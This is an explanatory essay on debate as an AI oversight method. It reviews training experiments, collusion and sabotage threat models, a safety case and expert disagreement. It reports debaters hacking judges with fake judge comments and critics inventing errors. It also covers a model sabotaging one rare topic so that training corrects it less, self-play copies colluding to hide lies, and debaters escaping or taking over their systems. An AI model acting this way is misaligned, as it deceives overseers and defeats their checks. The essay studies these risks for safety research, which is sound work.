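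Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. A word limit is a crude restriction because it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

A further test suggests that the judge was a bigger obstacle than the critic's lack of knowledge. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the right answers. A critic rewarded for correctly labelling solutions right or wrong learned to do so fairly accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. They think the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

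### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The team made the judge depend more on the debate by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself, and without a critic, the proposer hacked it very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer rebut the critic helped more. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone. Adding a rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

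This fits the theory in one respect, since a judge that could do less on its own benefited more from a longer debate. But the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The proposer responded in its rebuttal with capital letters and its own accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds, but say that the debaters did not behave as they had hoped.

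### Models with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the team told the proposer to hide a subtle error in its solution and convince the judge of a wrong answer. At first it followed the instruction, though sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly, probably because that was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Its peak accuracy was about the same as that of models with normal instructions.

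The proposer also dropped the instruction when it had no critic, so that change can't be attributed to debate. But the runs without a critic later failed in the usual way, while those with a critic held up better.

With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to always push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them as real. The proposer's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as when the critic had its normal instructions.

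Kenton and colleagues describe their experiments as "a relatively mild stress test". An instruction in a prompt is a weak substitute for deception learned in training, and they leave that harder case to future work.

In a later experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained Qwen3-30B to give convincing wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject. They then trained it through self-play debate, with instructions to answer "A" to every health question and to answer all other questions normally. Accuracy on the other subjects recovered towards its original level. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed that recovery further.

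The judges usually penalised the sabotage, so the debaters weren't hiding it well. The problem was that improvements on other subjects no longer carried over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When half of the questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same rate. When none were, health accuracy barely improved in debaters given the instruction, but training on the other subjects alone restored it in those without the instruction. Brown and colleagues call this effect "generalisation splitting", though they say they don't fully understand it.

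A model that misbehaves on only one rare topic gets far less correction from debate training than one that misbehaves on every problem. The DeepMind runs couldn't have revealed this, because the instruction to mislead applied to every problem, so every debate worked against it. Developers could add more debates on the rare topic, but only if they already knew which topic it was.

### Why the two mathematics experiments differ

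The two experiments on competition mathematics used nearly the same game, but the judge failed in opposite ways. In the Qwen experiment, the critic led the judge to reject correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiment, the clearest failure occurred without a critic, when the proposer led the judge to accept incorrect solutions. Adding a limited critic kept these errors in check.

| | Qwen experiment | Google DeepMind |
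|---|---|---|
| Problems | Easier, and the debater could already solve most of them | Harder, with about a third unsolved at the start |
| Debater's reasoning | At most 768 tokens at a time | No such cap on private reasoning |
| Critic's message | Up to several hundred words | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Effect of training with a critic on the judge | Rejected many more right answers | Stayed about as reliable for much longer |
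| Effect on the proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose and stayed near its peak |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the problems each team used. Qwen3-30B had almost mastered its problems before training began, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning. Their own debater still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions.

Easy problems also give the critic a stronger incentive to cheat. If 90% of the solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most 10% of the time, even with a perfect judge. It can win more often only by getting right answers rejected. If a third of the solutions are wrong, the critic has more to gain from finding real mistakes. The incentive to find real mistakes weakens as the proposer improves, so even a well-balanced game could drift towards false accusations later in training.

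The length of the critique probably also mattered, given what happened at DeepMind without a limit. But the experiments differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. Neither experiment used many judges, and the choice of judge may matter a great deal. When Carro and colleagues had AI models judge debates between untrained debaters, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068, so the fall could be due to chance).

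### How answers can improve while critiques get worse

The Qwen proposer kept improving even though the judge was rejecting so many right answers, probably because the proposer learns from comparisons. The researchers ran eight debates on each problem and rewarded each solution according to how far it scored above or below the average of the eight. A harsh critic lowers the average, but right answers can still score better than wrong ones.

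The invented figures below show how often the judge accepts each kind of answer.

| Situation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hacking | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| The critic attacks everything, but its attacks work better on wrong answers | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| The critic wins every time | 0% | 0% | None |
| The proposer has a trick that always works | 100% | 100% | None |

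If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% in the first row to 43% in the second, well below the 80% it would get by accepting every answer. But the proposer still does better by being right, so it can keep learning. The third row resembles the DeepMind runs with no word limit, and the fourth resembles the runs with no critic.

False rejections usually do less harm in training than false acceptances, because a proposer can learn what kind of wrong answer the judge accepts and produce more of it. If the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, the proposer learns little, but it isn't pushed towards wrong answers. However, if the critic's attacks work better on right answers than on wrong ones, training would teach the proposer to give wrong answers.

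Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic for a similar reason. They intend to give users only the proposer's first answer and discard everything the critic writes. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate and better aligned.

This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but accepting it means giving up some of the aims of the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would find honesty the best strategy. Here one model played both parts, so the same model learned both to give better answers and to invent quotations and exaggerate mistakes. Neither team measured whether those habits affected the model's honesty outside the debate.

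It is also unclear whether the critic has to train. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic must keep learning alongside the proposer. The experiments that selected the best of many drafts had suggested the opposite, but they didn't train any model.

### Why mathematics may flatter debate

Both teams chose mathematics because it let them compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. It also made debate easier, because the normal DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, and in the sample debates it often reworked the algebra before ruling on the critic's objection. A judge assessing a research plan or advice usually can't check arguments this way. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks.

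Competition solutions are also short enough for a critic to check every line, so these runs don't show how trained debaters would handle obfuscated arguments.

The mathematics problems may have made debate look worse in one respect. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a mistake can still end with the right number. Finding a mistake therefore didn't prove the answer wrong, and the judge sometimes had to solve the whole problem to be sure. A judge who only had to decide whether an argument was sound could have stopped at the first serious error.

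Kenton and colleagues plan to try debate on tasks without clear answers, so they suggest training with smaller models and using a stronger AI judge, kept out of the training, to estimate how good the results are. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training, but would miss any that also work on the stronger one.

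## What happens if the rival does not expose the lie

A critic could find the flaw in a false argument and keep quiet, even if it expected the judge to accept the objection. The judge would then see no objection, just as when an answer is right, and would count the silence in the answer's favour. Making the critic more capable doesn't help, because it would only be more certain of the flaw it was withholding. Debate's main protection against this is the way it rewards the debaters.

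### Why a deal can't pay inside the game

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, debate is zero-sum, so Alice cannot offer Bob anything in return for letting one of her lies through. By contrast, two suspects under questioning may both get shorter sentences if neither talks.

Alice could offer to return the favour in a later debate. Irving and colleagues considered this in 2018 and accepted that debaters might use information from past debates. They argued that this doesn't change optimal play, because treating every debate as a separate game does at least as well as any strategy that spans several debates.

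Suppose the game is fair, meaning that a debater who plays its best averages at least zero whatever the opponent does. Alice and Bob agree to take turns letting each other's lies through for ten debates, so each would win five and lose five, for a total of zero. But Bob breaks the deal in the first debate by exposing Alice's lie, and scores 1 instead of −1. The worst Alice can do in return is play her best in the other nine debates. Bob can do the same and average zero in those, so he finishes about 1 ahead, compared with zero if he had kept the deal.

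This reasoning holds when both players can play well and care only about the score, and when one player's gain is the other's loss. These conditions can fail in training. If both models can win, as in the format Elasky and colleagues tested with untrained debaters, training would reward them for agreeing on the same falsehood.

Bob also has to be able to play his best. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. If a critic stops improving, either because it can't or because it holds back, the proposer can keep winning while its answers get worse.

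### Two copies with an aim outside the game

The hardest condition to check is that debaters care only about the score. Suppose both debaters want a piece of insecure code to go into use, and each values that outcome at b points. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Outcome | Proposer | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic exposes the lie | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The judge accepts the lie, and b is 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
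| The judge accepts the lie, and b is 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, the critic loses the debate but still does better than if it had won. Raising an objection that succeeds with probability p changes the critic's expected payoff by p × (2 − b). The critic therefore does better by staying silent whenever b is more than 2, however likely the judge is to believe the objection. The debate reward is still zero-sum, but the debaters' overall payoffs are not, so the 2018 argument no longer applies.

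Self-play makes a shared aim more likely because both debaters are copies of one model, so both have any aim the model picked up in earlier training. They can also coordinate without a secret channel, because each can predict what the other will do from what it would do in the other's place. Two models from different developers might be less able to coordinate, but they would also be harder to keep evenly matched.

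When one model plays both roles, its combined reward is the same whichever side wins. In the Google DeepMind runs, for instance, the proposer earned r and the critic earned 1 − r, so the total was always 1. A model that maximized this total would gain nothing by exposing a lie.

However, the training algorithm rewards each role separately rather than optimizing that total, so if the critic ever raises the damaging objection and wins, the algorithm makes that objection more likely next time. Two copies can therefore keep colluding only if the critic almost never raises it. If the critic raises the objection once in 1,000 debates, 100,000 debates of training will reward it about 100 times. If the critic raises it once in a million debates, there is only about a 10% chance that it comes up at all during that training.

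In the training runs on competition mathematics, critics attacked even correct solutions, which is roughly the opposite of collusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because those models had no known goal outside the game, and the ones told to mislead were following a prompt.

Irving argues that a model trained on short tasks could still pursue long-term aims. The interviewer, Tom Reed, had asked him about Rohin Shah's argument that developers will mostly train models on tasks lasting a week or at most a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be worthwhile. Irving called the argument "completely wrong". A plan can take years to carry out even if each part, including writing the plan, takes less than a week. A model that learns to do week-long tasks and correct its mistakes may already have the skills it needs. The same reply applies to debates that last a few turns, since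 a model doesn't need a long debate to serve a long-term aim.

### What the 2025 safety case has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The safety case holds only if four claims are true.

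| Claim | Evidence so far | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent has become good at debate | Self-play has improved win rates and, in mathematics, answers | The agent tried the strategies that would have won |
| The game: an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Proofs about idealised debaters, and mixed results with human and AI judges | Debaters can find the flaws that matter, and the human input is good |
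| Deployment: the agent stays about as honest in use | Very little, since the published training runs end before deployment | Continued training corrects the agent before lies build up |
| Cost of errors: the use can tolerate some lies | Depends on the use, which the developer can examine | No single lie, or small number of lies, is enough for a disaster |

The first half of Buhl and colleagues' argument is that debate solves outer alignment when combined with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment means that the reward favours the behaviour the developer wants. None of the three additions to debate is fully available.

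An exploration guarantee is a reason to believe that the model tried the winning strategies often enough for training to reinforce them. Exploration is a problem in all reinforcement learning, but it is much worse when a model deliberately avoids a strategy. High scores in self-play can't provide the guarantee, because two copies that both hold back each win half their debates, as two perfect players would in a fair game. The developer could plant known errors and see whether the critic reports them, but the critic might recognise the test, and the errors a person can plant may be easier to find than those a stronger model could hide.

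In a simplified version of debate, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training with weaker judges was slower to correct models disposed to underperform on chosen topics.

Even a model that has explored every strategy might lie, because lying might be the best one. The second claim therefore needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is a partial solution, but it also rejects true answers whose arguments are fragile. Irving, who co-wrote both that protocol and the safety case, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He expects the problem to affect any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves, not just debate.

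The deployment claim depends on how the agent behaves on questions unlike those in training. Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot project he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained the model to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and later trained it to write poetry too. It still answered factual questions properly, but it would write racist poems. A current model might not make that mistake, but Irving thinks developers rely too much on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

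Buhl and colleagues would keep training the agent during deployment. Suppose it answers 10,000 questions a day, and the developer runs debates on a random 1% of them. If the agent starts lying in 2% of its answers, about two of its 200 daily lies will be debated, with an 87% chance of at least one on the first day. A working critic would therefore reveal the change quickly, but nearly all of the first day's false answers would already be in use. Continued training limits how long the agent can go on lying, but only if the critic does not collude with it.

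The safety case therefore also needs the fourth claim. Suppose the agent lies in one of every 1,000 results and the company uses 10,000 results. The company should expect about ten lies. If ruining the research would take hundreds of false results, ten would do little harm. If a single lie is enough to cause disaster, and lies occur at random, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 22,000.

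A deceptive agent could be honest about routine results and lie only about the few that decide whether a dangerous successor goes into use. Showing that the agent is mostly honest is therefore not enough. The developer also has to show that even the worst-placed lies would not put such a successor into use. Buhl and colleagues limit the case to low-stakes uses, where harm builds up over many errors. Much ordinary research probably qualifies, but a final decision to release a powerful system does not.

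Debate hasn't yet shown much benefit on the task in the safety case. In an early test, *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

### Wanting to win too much

Collusion happens when debaters care too little about winning, but Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, worries about debaters that care too much. He raised this objection in response to *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a written discussion between Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone. Byrnes thought his objection was similar to Yudkowsky's.

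Byrnes argued that debaters who plan ahead and pick whatever will make them win will very probably think of escaping from the computer system that confines them and hacking the judge or the other debater. He doubted that debaters who don't plan in this way would be capable enough to do anything decisive about the risks of AI. He soon accepted that he had left out a third possibility, a model that tries to win while following the spirit of the rules, but he thought the most straightforward kind of debate training probably wouldn't produce one.

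Byrnes's reason is that rewarding wins makes some aspect of winning attractive to the model, but nothing in the reward makes taking over the world attractive or repellent in itself. He therefore expects the model to be as indifferent to takeover itself as people are to whether the pebbles on a pavement lie an even number of centimetres apart. The model would judge a takeover only by whether it helped to get more of whatever the model had learned to want. Byrnes put the chance that it would help at more than 50%, and said he might go above 80 or 90% before he stopped feeling able to judge.

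A zero-sum reward doesn't prevent a debater from taking over its rival's computer so that the rival can't expose its lies. The debater is still trying to win, as the rules intend. A stronger incentive to win would reduce the risk of collusion but increase this risk. Debate needs opponents that try as hard as they can to win while staying within the rules, and the reward alone doesn't specify what the rules allow.

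Shah replied that a model can be very capable without trying to win in such an extreme sense. People plan what to say in an argument but rarely consider seizing power to win it. Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the 2022 discussion, answered that planning a reply and seizing power are points on a continuum. In his view, a person who thinks about which reply would work best is already searching for a strategy, and a more dangerous system searches a wider range of strategies more effectively.

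Shah agreed about the continuum but doubted that progress has to move along it that way. A model could improve mainly by getting better at searching the same range of moves. For instance, it might become far better at spotting a false step in a proof without ever considering an attack on the judge's computer. He imagined developers making debaters more capable without adding safeguards and getting lucky, because the models surpassed people at alignment research before they started making dangerous plans. He didn't recommend this approach. Even in that scenario, he thought a 50% chance of catastrophe was plausible, or perhaps 30%, though he said the figure was very unstable.

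Shah and Byrnes were fairly close on the odds. They differed more on whether useful ability requires a search that includes moves outside the game. Shah thought Yudkowsky was confident that it does, and couldn't see what knowledge justified that confidence.

The mathematics runs give Byrnes some support on a smaller scale. The DeepMind proposer broke the spirit of the rules by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, because doing so won rewards. But it did this only within the text of its own solution, so we can't tell from this example whether a stronger debater would look for ways to win outside the debate.

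### Where Irving and the critics part

Yudkowsky and Irving argued in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, and each held a hand high or low to show how much he disagreed. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligent AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors," and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

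Irving disagrees even though he doesn't find current methods convincing. He told 80,000 Hours that no method now used to supervise ever stronger models definitely works at scale, and that nobody can yet prove that one would, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence. He also accepts the basic argument for instrumental convergence, which is that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may seek both. And he sees no strong reason why a model that cheats in small ways would become good once it could do something much worse.

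These views are close to Byrnes's premises. Byrnes objected to debate in its most straightforward form, and he left open whether developers could lower the risk by adding things to the training that shape the model's motives. Irving doesn't claim that plain debate is enough either. He describes the leading companies' approach as a mixture of training a good character into the model, having models help supervise themselves, and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work but calls it "very dicey".

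Irving hopes that the outcome depends on where training starts. If a model starts close enough to good behaviour, it may help produce training signals that keep it there or bring it closer, even as it becomes more capable than the people supervising it. Irving calls this a good "basin of attraction". A model that starts too far away could drift towards worse and worse cheating. Some training methods may have no good state for a model to settle into, and training hard enough with those methods would end in disaster wherever the model began. Irving thinks any of these possibilities could be true.

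For debate, this means that the critic's honesty matters before the game can enforce it. A critic already inclined to report a lie will raise the objection, win, and become more likely to object again. If the critic is instead inclined to let the lie succeed, it will avoid the objection, and training will have nothing to reinforce. With the same rules and judge, training could make the debaters more honest in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second. Byrnes does not dispute that starting motives matter, but he expects ordinary debate training to supply the wrong ones.

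The disagreement with Yudkowsky is also about what people can achieve in time. Irving thinks superintelligence could well arrive within two or three years, and says the right moment to slow down has already passed. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation working on several approaches, including debate-like oversight and the mathematics behind it. He hopes a few of them will succeed, and doesn't think the plan needs them all to. He is optimistic partly because a computer can check a proof, so AI systems may speed up theoretical work more than experiments. He also thinks safe training methods may be slower than unsafe ones, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that even a temporary pause could give developers room to use them. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, this plan will fail even if a suitable method exists.

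We can't yet learn much from experiments about how superintelligent models would debate. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. He takes this as a clear sign that today's tests don't resemble debates between superintelligent models, which he expects to have no such trouble.
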